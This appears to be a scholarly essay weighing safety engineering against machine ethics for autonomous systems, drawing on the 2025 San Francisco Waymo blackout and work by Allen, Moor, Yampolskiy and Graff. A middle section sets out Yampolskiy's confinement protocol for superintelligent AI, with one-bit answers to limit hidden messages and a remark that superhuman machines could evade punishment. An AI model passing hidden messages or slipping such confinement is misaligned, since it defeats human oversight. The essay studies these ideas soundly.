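# Safety engineering versus machine ethics: can controlled testing show what autonomous systems will do in the open world?

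## What safety engineering and machine ethics each propose

Autonomous systems are machines and programs, such as driverless taxis, hospital robots and software agents, that act for long stretches without a person directing each step. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to keep them from doing harm. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, design, restrictions on use, testing and proof to make harm acceptably unlikely. Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. Safety engineers want people to settle beforehand what a machine may do. Machine ethicists reply that nobody can foresee every situation a machine will meet, so it needs some way to weigh the consequences of its actions.

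Supporters of safety engineering and of machine ethics can both cite a power cut in San Francisco to support their approach. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions, some in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

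According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these confirmation checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they worked in smaller outages. But the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the congestion. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* mentions one wait of 53 minutes. A company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars need not contact remote staff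 at dark lights.

A safety engineer can say that the remedy was a better instruction, which a more thorough hazard analysis might have produced sooner. A machine ethicist can reply that the instruction came only after the event, and that the next surprise will be different. They disagree about whether behaviour under controlled conditions predicts behaviour outside them, and whether anyone can specify in advance the right response to every situation.

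### Terms used in testing

The blackout also illustrates most of the vocabulary that engineers use for these questions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled environment | A laboratory, simulator, test track or sandbox whose contents the testers choose and limit | A closed track on which staff position every dummy pedestrian |
| Open world | Conditions of use that the designers neither chose nor fully listed | A city in which a third of electricity customers lose power at once |
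| Operational design domain | The stated conditions (place, speed, weather, task) in which the maker intends a system to work | A shuttle that runs only on one campus, in daylight, below 25 km/h |
| Specification | A statement of what the system should do in given circumstances | "Treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop" |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its specification | Switching off a light on the test track to see whether the car stops and takes its turn |
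| Validation | Checking that the specification is what people need in actual use | Finding out whether the four-way-stop rule, with its calls for confirmation, keeps traffic moving in a large outage |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the situations sampled in testing and those met in use | Experience of small outages, followed by a very large one |

If Waymo's account is right, the cars did roughly what the company had specified, including calling for confirmation, but the specification did not suit an outage of that size, which is a failure of validation. Waymo is an interested party, and outsiders have little to check its account against. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". A commentary from Stanford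 Law School's Center for Internet and Society drew attention to robotaxis blocking one another, a problem that a test of one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed. Such blockages are hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

### Machine ethics

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) base part of their case for the field on how engineers build large systems. Hundreds of people contribute to one machine, separate companies and teams make the components, and nobody may fully understand how the assembled system will respond to a complex flow of new inputs. Engineers therefore often find that they "can't predict how a system will act in a new situation". Meanwhile, robots were moving from factories, where they had encountered only trained workers, into hospitals, museums and homes.

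An autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the person it injures. Allen and colleagues concluded that, to minimise harm, the system must itself register the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose among them accordingly. Trusting such a system requires "something more than traditional product safety". They called it an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that reasons about what it ought to do without a human deciding in real time. They left open whether it could have a mind, and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

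Colin Allen and two colleagues give an example from Allen's own experience. He drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it nearly 2,000 miles from home. The card company's computer found no trail of purchases leading across the country and flagged the account as suspicious. Allen telephoned to explain, and a human agent removed the flag. A reasonable rule had given the wrong answer in a case that did not fit it, and the three suggested that an automated medical system could refuse a life-saving operation in the same way. The example supports machine ethics less than it may seem to, because a person corrected the error. Allen and colleagues accepted that if artificial moral agents prove to have clear limits, people will have to intervene more in what computers and robots decide. Critics have also disputed the inference that a machine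 should make moral judgements because nobody can predict what it will do.

In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach granted that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response to each. But he argued that a machine needs an explicit way of evaluating its options if it is likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate. The only alternative he saw was to stop extending autonomous machines to more and more activities.

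The philosopher James Moor supplied a classification that much of the field still uses. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished the following:

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, in their design. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots of the ground or of another plane, and cash machines check the balance and cap withdrawals.
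- Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting, belong here.
- Full ethical agents make such judgements too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

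A car with a four-way-stop rule is an implicit agent, and so is most of what safety engineers build. Moor thought that stopping there was "to be content with too little" and recommended explicit agents as the target. But in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A braking system that ranks possible collisions by severity, for example, could be classed as either. Clear cases of explicit agents remain scarce. Winfield (2025), a roboticist who has tested such machines in the laboratory, said in the talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that no ethical robots were in real-world use.

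Moor also described a hypothetical program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year. It works properly until 2000, then treats new dates as older than those of the 1990s. Moor classed it as an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards, although its code does not change. A tester in 1995 would have missed the fault by trying only dates from that decade, but could have found it by entering a date in 2001.

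How a machine should come by its ethics is a separate matter, on which Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, a paper of 2005, provided the standard labels. In a top-down approach the designers give the machine explicit rules or a moral theory, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian instruction to seek the greatest good of the greatest number. In a bottom-up approach the machine learns from cases or experience, for instance by trying various actions and receiving a reward for the praiseworthy ones. Hybrids combine the two. (Winfield's talk attaches the labels the other way round, with training as top-down and rules as bottom-up.)

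Moral principles are hard to program because they often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and because an action's consequences are endless, so a program cannot calculate them all. Learning has a different weakness. Upbringing does not reliably produce moral human beings, and Allen and colleagues doubted that training would be more dependable with machines. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two underappreciated reasons for preferring rules, both of which would matter to a safety engineer. They make a machine's behaviour more predictable and its decisions easier to scrutinise.

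### Safety engineering

The best-known attack on machine ethics is *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2013) made two main objections. Ethical norms differ between people and societies, so no single code could satisfy humanity as a whole. And a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, because humans do. He concluded that people have no use for machines that debate right and wrong, and should build ones that are "inherently safe and law abiding".

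Allen and colleagues had raised the second objection themselves, so it does not really count against them. They discussed a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine, and they warned that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. Moral disagreement is the more serious difficulty, but safety engineering faces it too, since somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and which laws the machine should obey.

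In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview about the paper, Muehlhauser asked how the approach differed from machine ethics. Yampolskiy compared safety engineering to product design, where the designer's concern is product liability: "Does the system strictly follow formal specifications?" He gave the example of a military drone, which has to make an ethical decision if it chooses for itself whom to fire at, but not if it finds possible targets and leaves the decision to a human.

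In his 2013 paper, Yampolskiy considered machines that might become far more intelligent than people. The safety engineering he proposed relies mainly on confinement and proof rather than trial runs.

Confinement means preventing the system from exchanging information with the outside world unless its keepers authorise it. People would ask it only "safe questions", which a human could answer unaided given enough time, and a panel of experts would review each question beforehand. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each needing about three years of work, and no reason to prefer either. The scientist could ask the machine which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a bad answer would delay the cure by about three years but not prevent it.

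Safety proofs are meant for systems that redesign themselves. Ideally, each new generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. Yampolskiy listed the obstacles: errors multiply as a system grows more complex, a single bug would void every guarantee, and a hardware fault could introduce a bug after the design was finished. In the interview, Yampolskiy conceded that the best anyone could hope for was a probabilistic proof that a system respects some fixed constraints, and called this "far from 'safe' for an unrestricted set of inputs". A system in the open world faces an unrestricted set of inputs. Yampolskiy concluded that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them.

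The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Allen and colleagues wrote about driverless trains, robot vacuum cleaners and credit-card computers. Yampolskiy's confinement protocol would be no use for any of these, because they have to act on the outside world to do their jobs. Restrictions on such machines are milder, and include an operational design domain, speed limits and remote supervision.

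### Where the two positions meet

Yampolskiy and Fox expanded Yampolskiy's earlier conference paper in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). They kept its complaint about machine ethics but gave up much of the alternative it had proposed, and now treated confinement as a stopgap. They reported a general consensus that no set of rules can capture every possible situation, and added that an advanced machine may behave dangerously in situations its makers did not use "to program, train, or test" it. The earlier paper had quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson's view that people need only share a good law with robots, whatever the robots' values. Yampolskiy and Fox rejected this view for superhuman machines, which could evade punishment and would have nothing to gain from trade.

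They proposed goals that cover the whole range of human values instead of external constraints. "The AI must want to cooperate," they wrote. This is close to what machine ethicists had been asking for. They argued that people cannot list the situations in advance, which is close to the reason Allen and colleagues gave in 2006.

The two approaches still differed over how much to leave to the machine. Machine ethicists expect it to deliberate case by case and accept that it will sometimes be unsure. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted its values in place from the beginning, with a proof that it would keep them. They would let it make non-trivial moral judgements about people only if its makers were confident, "preferably with mathematical certainty", that the judgements were right. They acknowledged that no proof that a machine would keep its values existed. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, which they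 summarised as showing that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. The theorem might prevent a machine from proving that its successor is safe. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy called human values too inconsistent and changeable for anyone to program, so his view is not clear from the joint paper alone.

Both camps also test their machines or intend to. Yampolskiy called for limited AI systems to experiment on, and cited the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion to restrict AI systems to simulated worlds until people fully understand how they tend to behave. That plan works only if behaviour in the simulation carries over to the real world. Allen and colleagues asked for criteria and tests of a machine's moral aptitude. Moor wanted to gather evidence about a robot's ethical competence much as one would for a person, by asking it to justify its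 decisions or comparing them with human ones.

Yampolskiy and Fox objected that testing a machine's moral answers measures how well it predicts what people will say, not whether it will act on those answers. Moor claimed only that good results would establish competence in one area of decisions, and he said that computers cope poorly with "open, unpredictable environments". Machine ethicists who distrust the engineers' tests because nobody can list every situation face the same difficulty when they test a machine's moral judgement.

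## The argument that unpredictable machines need moral judgement

The argument from unpredictability that Allen and colleagues made in 2006 became one of the standard reasons for building artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, discuss it under the heading "complexity". It has four steps:

1. Robots are becoming so complex that their makers cannot know what they will do in new situations.
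2. Engineers cannot foresee every situation that a robot will meet among people.
3. Engineers therefore cannot program a suitable response to every morally difficult situation in advance.
4. The robot therefore needs moral competence of its own to govern its actions.

An unpredictable machine and an unpredictable world are different problems, and either can occur without the other. A program that plays a board game may surprise its makers with every move, although they know everything that can happen on the board. The San Francisco power cut, by contrast, was an unexpected change in the machines' surroundings.

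The first three steps also do not fully support the conclusion. Someone who accepts that engineers cannot program every response could still keep the robot out of difficult situations, or have it stop and call a person. And moral competence is a remedy only if it works in situations that nobody prepared the robot for.

### Restrictions, safety features and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, then both at the Technical University of Delft, reply that people can restrict the context in which a complex machine operates. Their example is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know its next move, but this raises no moral problem because it can only play Go.

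Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also point to ordinary safety features. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people, and a light on the cooker warns that the hob is hot. People also limit where they use dangerous tools, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem.

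The complexity argument concerns hazards that nobody has identified. The lawn mower is a poor answer to it, because the designers know where the blade is and what it can do. The lift door sensor is a better one. It reopens the door for a child, a suitcase or a dog on a lead, whether or not the designer thought of dogs. Engineers do not have to foresee every situation if the same response is right in all of them.

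The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argued that any everyday situation can become morally charged, so whatever a robot does, or fails to do, may harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that on this view kettles and telephones would also need moral reasoning, particularly if harm includes the misuse of personal data. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program used on emergency calls, checks the caller's speech and breathing for signs of a heart attack. Lives may depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision.

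They also accuse machine ethicists of reducing ethics to safety. Ethics deals with rights, freedoms and rival ideas of a good life, they argue, and only a very crude account of it would stop at preventing harm. They say that makers whose aim is to prevent harm should call their products "safe robots", and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

### Answers from machine ethicists

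*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight authors, who often disagree with one another. Winfield agrees with the critics that complexity is no special reason to build artificial moral agents. He argues that all robots behave more or less unpredictably in the real world because the world is unpredictable, especially with people in it. He adds that if artificial moral agents ever became practical, they would need tougher standards of verification and validation than other robots.

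Alejandro Rosas, of the National University of Colombia, thinks the argument is really about how much a machine knows. AlphaGo is unpredictable but knows only Go, so it needs no ethics. A care robot can follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Its programmers derive these rules from moral principles that the robot itself does not represent. In Rosas's view, only a machine that moves about freely and can learn facts of every kind needs moral reasoning. Such a machine would learn how harm comes about, and it would be unwise to build it without the knowledge that harm is bad. Rosas says no such robot exists yet, so on his account the argument is about future machines.

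Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical software together, accept the problem. Their solution is to have a single principle, learned from cases on which ethicists agree, drive everything their machines do. They say this ideally ensures ethical behaviour even in unanticipated situations, and they report having observed such behaviour in their projects.

Erica Neely and Ben Byford doubt that people can rely on restrictions for long. Neely expects general-purpose machines to need flexibility that AlphaGo does not need. Byford predicts that people will apply AlphaGo's descendants beyond Go to satisfy shareholders and human curiosity.

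Fabio Fossa argues that people cannot put a machine in a moral situation without giving it a moral role. If a person needs moral agency to do a task, automating the whole task hands the moral part to the machine too. He thinks Corti, which assists emergency call operators, proves little because a human still completes the work. A fair comparison would be an emergency service with no human operators. Designers could make a machine stop whenever a situation called for moral evaluation, but it would then no longer be autonomous, and few people would want it.

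Adam Poulsen is more cautious than Fossa. He would let robots make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations, and never let those decisions override their safety features. He imagines a self-driving wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anyone. To respect the user's independence, it lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, but it takes control back if a collision threatens. Many safety engineers could accept this wheelchair. But by setting these limits, Poulsen gives up much of the complexity argument, since somebody has to foresee a situation to predetermine it.

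Writers are more united in rejecting the charge that machine ethics is only safety under another name. Fossa describes a robot that keeps feeding a patient of sound mind after she has decided to stop eating. The robot is safe, because it does her no physical harm, but many people would think its behaviour wrong. The Andersons add that the right action sometimes does harm, as when a robot pushes a child over to keep the child from running in front of a car.

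Formosa and Ryan (2021), in *Making Moral Machines*, turn such examples into a general test. A safe toaster is enough, they say, but other machines need moral judgement in three kinds of case:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, for instance when someone has fallen into a river.
- The safety of one person competes with that of another.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine.

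They add the condition that leaving the decision to a person must be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

This is a good answer to the charge about safety, but it gives little support to the complexity argument. People have foreseen these kinds of cases, so designers could choose a policy for each beforehand. Formosa and Ryan themselves describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is inevitable, swerves towards the smaller number. They think engineers could probably build a very simplistic version, and they class it as an artificial moral agent limited to one domain. It would adjust to new numbers of pedestrians, but by a rule that a programmer had written in advance. Rosas would let the law settle such dilemmas and build the cars to comply, without moral reasoning of their own.

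Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that these cases arise only if people let them. Designers could send a separate rescue robot to the river, and the law could require a human decision wherever safety conflicts with something else. But Formosa and Ryan point out that emergency braking leaves no time to consult anyone. A law requiring consultation would therefore amount to a ban on driverless cars. Sison and Redín would not regard such a ban as absurd. They observe that people can also decline to use landmines and nuclear weapons that already exist.

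They also object that moral machines multiply the problems of complexity, because moral reasoning adds software whose behaviour somebody has to predict. Formosa and Ryan come close to conceding this when they discuss public trust, citing Heather Roff and David Danks's argument that the more autonomous a system is, the less predictable it can be in new circumstances. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, but an autonomous weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. Most people would welcome that behaviour, but it makes the weapon harder to predict, and unpredictability was the reason for wanting moral competence.

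### When a restriction holds

AlphaGo's restriction is secure because the program can only choose moves, and nothing from outside the game can enter it. The restriction also doesn't make the program less useful, since its only job is to play Go. Robbins (2019) extends the idea in *AI and the path to envelopment*, recommending that we constrain AI within physical and virtual "microenvironments" instead of requiring its algorithms to be transparent.

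A dishwasher is an example of envelopment because it washes dishes inside a box, where it cannot strike a bystander as a humanoid robot at the sink might. As Formosa and Ryan summarise the proposal, people have enveloped an AI system when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Driverless cars would operate in a special zone closed to human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, with signs and markings that the cars could read in any weather.

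Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would expose people to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. This assumes that driverless cars would be safer than human drivers outside the zones, which testing and experience have to establish. They also argue that zones would not exclude every surprise, because a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get through the barrier. That is true, but a safety engineer needs to show only that harm is acceptably unlikely. Formosa and Ryan set a higher standard when they write that the only way to keep driverless cars where they cannot harm anyone is not to build or use them. Driverless cars could also be restricted in many milder ways than a sealed zone, such as by limiting them to a fixed route, a low speed or daylight hours.

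Milder restrictions leave a machine more useful but are harder to maintain. Limits on where, how fast and in what weather a machine operates do not control what other people and things do around it. In San Francisco, for example, the traffic lights went dark on streets where Waymo's taxis already operated. A care robot may never leave one flat, but the person who lives there can fall, refuse food or let in a stranger.

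Owners also have a reason to relax restrictions, because a machine that is allowed to do more is more useful. Fossa thinks it naive to expect purely moral considerations to decide which tasks people automate. Sison and Redín believed in 2021 that market pressure for driverless cars was waning, and cited a forecast that the shift to them would take 30 years. Just over four years later, Waymo was running enough driverless taxis in San Francisco that they held up traffic during a power cut.

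Restriction therefore works best when the boundary is built into the mechanism and the machine can do its whole job inside it. For other machines, designers can look for a response that is safe in every situation, as reopening is for a lift door. Stopping to ask for help was not always safe for driverless taxis, because it failed in the San Francisco power cut. The case for machine ethics is strongest for machines like these, which have to move among strangers to be useful and have no response that is always safe.

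### What scholars think

*Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed scholars who had published on AI ethics about these disputes. The researchers sent 277 invitations between June and December 2020, and 50 people completed the survey. They used Q-methodology, a technique for finding groups of people who see a subject in a similar way. Each participant sorted 45 statements into columns from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most). The end columns had fewer places than the middle ones, so participants had to weigh the statements against one another. The researchers then used factor analysis to group people with similar sortings and constructed a typical sorting for each group.

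The sortings of 42 participants produced five perspectives. The table lists each perspective's scores for three statements, as reported in the survey's supplement, *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*.

| Perspective | Participants defining it | Moral competence is needed because nobody can know what machines will do in new situations | Safety features, codes, certification and limits on use are enough to ensure that machines will not hurt people | We need safe, law-abiding machines, not full ethical agents |
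|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics is the way forward | 13 | +3 | −4 | −3 |
| Ethical verification is safe and sufficient | 9 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Machines should be morally uncertain and hold human values | 8 | +4 | −5 | −2 |
| Machines cannot moralise | 9 | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| Machines are superior moral agents | 3 | +2 | −3 | −3 |

All five perspectives favour the statement about new situations and reject the one about safety features. This seems to support the complexity argument, but the result is partly due to the wording, since hardly anyone thinks that precautions can *ensure* that a technology never hurts people. One participant compared precautions to the practices that have made air accidents very rare without eliminating them, and a safety engineer would agree.

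The statement about new situations also leaves open whose moral competence is needed. Martinho and colleagues report disagreement over whether the machine or its designer should have it. This ambiguity may be why the group that thinks machines cannot moralise gave the statement +4. The same group gave +5 to the view that computers lack the understanding to make a moral assessment, and favoured machines that are, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "inherently safe and law abiding".

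The sizes of the groups do not show how common each view is among scholars, and Martinho and colleagues do not claim that they do. A survey of opinions also cannot establish whether a machine with moral competence would behave well in a new situation. Opinions depend on current technology as well. One participant had been far more optimistic about moral machines before being disappointed by GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

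Later literature has not produced a consensus. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. Only Formosa and Ryan openly advocated developing artificial moral agents. Two papers opposed it, including van Wynsberghe and Robbins's, and seven were neutral. A single reviewer found the papers, partly by following citations, so the count is only a rough guide to the field. Reiter and colleagues also note that researchers generally test prototypes in controlled environments, which lack the unexpected moral dilemmas of real use.

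### Testing moral judgement

Suppose a company gives a care robot moral judgement so that it can cope with situations nobody foresaw. The company has to check that this judgement is good before sending the robot into people's homes, but its testers can try only the situations they think of. Programmers could have written a response to each of those, so the robot needs judgement only for the situations that the tests leave out.

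The main difficulty for machine ethics is that moral reasoning makes a machine more complex. If complex machines are unpredictable, a machine with moral reasoning is unpredictable too. Adding a second layer of judgement to supervise the first would not solve this, because that layer would also need testing.

The Andersons report that their machines behaved well in unanticipated situations, but this does not remove the difficulty, because a case can be new to the learning program even if the researchers selected it. One participant in the survey, from the group most favourable to machine ethics, wrote that systems did not yet generalise to unknown situations reliably enough for moral decisions, but that moral competence could help to prevent bad decisions in such situations.

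The best reply is that nobody demands exhaustive tests of people. A driving examiner watches a learner for perhaps 40 minutes on a few local roads, and the licence allows the learner to drive at night, in snow and in unfamiliar cities. The examiner has inferred a general ability from a small sample. Neely makes a related point in Poulsen and colleagues, that people trust others because of what they do most of the time, even though those others are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. A machine ethicist can add that judgement is well suited to sampling because it is one ability applied to many cases. If a machine's responses are programmed separately, a thousand correct ones are little evidence of what it will do in a case that the programmers left out.

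But a driving examiner relies on what they already know about people. A learner has spent about sixteen years or more seeing, walking and dealing with others, so the test covers only the skills that driving adds. Someone who brakes for a child in a school uniform will also brake for a child dressed as a pumpkin, and the examiner doesn't need to check. A machine may pass the same test by relying on some feature of the test situations that is absent elsewhere. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether trained judgement carries over to new situations.

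Licensing authorities also have the records of millions of earlier drivers, which show roughly how people drive after passing the test. A new kind of machine has no such record, and a major software change makes any record it later builds up less informative.

If an examiner passes a bad driver, the danger comes from one car. The cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault that the test missed can affect all of them at once. A human driver who fears a fine or a ban also has a reason to keep driving as carefully as in the test. Penalties do not deter an automated car, although they can influence its manufacturer.

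Testers can strengthen the inference by having different people build the moral judgement and examine it. The examiners would devise whole kinds of situation that the builders had not heard of, then test both the robot with moral judgement and a simpler one that stops and calls for help. If the simpler robot did as well, the complexity argument would give no reason to install anything more. If the robot with judgement did better, that would be evidence for machine ethics, though its strength would depend on how closely the test situations resembled those in the open world. Safety engineers face the same problem, but they often have less to prove. For example, a lift sensor only has to detect that something is in the doorway.

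## Whether a programmer can specify the right response in advance

The argument from unpredictability assumes that engineers must foresee a situation before they can program a response to it. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), including Winfield and Yampolskiy, go further in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, writing that an algorithm "necessarily includes a specification of all possible scenarios" in which it may have to make an ethical decision. Their paper came out of a week of discussions between philosophers and engineers, and the remark was a plea for the two professions to work together, since a machine needs an algorithm where people can manage with general advice about good behaviour.

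The claim confuses the requirement that a program give some output for every input with the requirement that every output be acceptable. Any programmer can meet the first requirement by writing a few rules and ending with "otherwise, stop", which covers even situations that nobody imagined. Waymo's taxis had a response to every dark traffic light in San Francisco, but it was a poor one when thousands of lights failed together.

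An algorithm can give the right output without a list of cases. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others works for infinitely many pairs. But a program needs a fixed format for its inputs, and a fact that has no place in the format cannot affect the output. If a robot's sensors give the same readings for a sleeping patient and an unconscious one, the robot will treat them alike, whether a programmer wrote its rules or it learned them from examples.

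### Counting situations

Suppose a care robot describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is awake, whether a visitor is in the room and whether a medicine is overdue. Each feature doubles the number of possible situations, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576. A programmer who chose the response to one situation every second, without stopping, would finish in about 12 days. With 40 features there are 2^40 situations, about 1.1 trillion, and the work would take almost 35,000 years.

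General rules make the list much shorter. If each situation is described by n yes-or-no features, a rule that specifies k of them gives the response for 2^(n−k) situations. With 40 features, the rule "if the patient has stopped breathing, call an ambulance" specifies one feature and covers about 550 billion situations.

The rule also gives the wrong response in some situations, for instance when a dying patient has refused resuscitation and asked to be left at home. An exception that depends on ten features covers only one situation in 1,024, but that is still more than a billion situations. Most possible situations will never occur, so the count is a poor guide to how often the robot will go wrong. But there are too many situations for anyone to read through to find the exceptions.

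### Why rules have exceptions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of general terms. Defining "vehicle" only partly helps, because the words in the definition also have doubtful cases. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined townspeople who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it still seems wrong for the rule to exclude it.

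In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot provide for every case in advance. They do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and they have not settled exactly what they want. If they ban vehicles from a park, for example, they have no occasion to decide how much quiet they would give up for children's pleasure until somebody arrives with a toy car. Better foresight would therefore not be enough. Hart granted that lawmakers could provide for everything in a world with a finite number of known features, but he denied that we live in one.

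A robot with 40 yes-or-no features does operate in such a world, but only because somebody has decided how to map the real world onto those features. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into true-or-false statements, and that a programmer can implement a general term only under one restricted interpretation. Open texture remains a problem for programs that read ordinary language, including language models trained on written specifications.

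The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated a different source of exceptions, the frame problem, with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on it too. The robot knew this, but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still working through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

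John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969 for the narrower problem of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. Dennett's version matters more for specification. "Fetch the battery unless doing so is dangerous" is a good rule, but a robot can follow it only if it detects the danger in time. Given a description of the wagon, a present-day language model would probably identify the bomb as a danger. Training on huge amounts of text can apparently supply much of the sense of relevance that Dennett's robots lacked, although nobody can write out what such a model has learned as a list of rules.

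The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that morality cannot be reduced to a set of rules. However carefully someone writes a moral code, he wrote, sooner or later "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (Graff, 2024) applies this thesis to "functionally moral" systems, which are not full moral agents but do the right thing reliably enough in a certain range of situations. That range may be as wide as human life or as narrow as distributing supplies in one hospital.

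Graff's example is a care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. A programmer might write a rule that the robot should alert the family if the patient refuses and going without the medicine raises the risk of a lethal disease. Whether this rule is right depends on whether the patient can still make rational decisions and whether his family is overbearing. The programmer could add a condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern from cues such as tone of voice and frequency of visits.

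Drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Graff argues that adding more rules would not solve the problem, because rules apply to features that can recur, and some of what matters between two people is particular to them and their shared history. This argument is persuasive about friendship but less so about medicine, where hospitals already require staff to follow general rules about consent and confidentiality, and accept that the rules will sometimes fit a case badly.

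People make moral mistakes too, as Graff acknowledges, but others can correct them by pointing out what they overlooked. Engineers can correct a rule-based machine only by adding another rule, which fixes one fault without making the machine more sensitive in general. That is a real disadvantage, but engineers can make the correction in every machine of that type overnight.

Graff thinks that learning from examples, which machine ethicists might hope would avoid the difficulty, has its own weakness. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules. Suppose a care robot learns to stop a forgetful patient on a strict gluten-free diet from buying bread. It may have learned to prevent harm from gluten, or only to block anything shaped like a loaf. Nobody can tell which rule it learned until gluten-free bread comes on the market and the robot blocks that too.

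Graff argues that we can judge from a human learner's reasons whether they have understood the point, but that nobody can ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view. The claim about neural networks is out of date, since people now ask language models to do this every day and get sensible answers. But Yampolskiy and Fox's objection still applies, because a sensible answer does not show how the model will act.

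### Where codification works

Graff still thinks rules can succeed in a limited domain if designers can list nearly all the features that might matter morally and state, without exceptions, how each one matters. Charisi and colleagues likewise recommend rule-based methods for limited domains with predictable contexts. Such a domain amounts to an operational design domain with moral conditions in place of weather and speed.

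Graff suggests looking for such domains in public life, where officials are supposed to ignore personal ties, and in decisions that nobody wants left to individual discretion. Disaster triage, the rationing of medical care when there are too many casualties, is a good candidate. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it, partly so that the choice does not depend on the moral intuitions of individual staff.

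Graff uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to warn against assuming that every public decision can be made by rules written in advance. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly over innocent administrative errors. The causes were complex, but several politicians and journalists blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to judge cases individually. It is hard to write a general rule that distinguishes fraud from an honest mistake.

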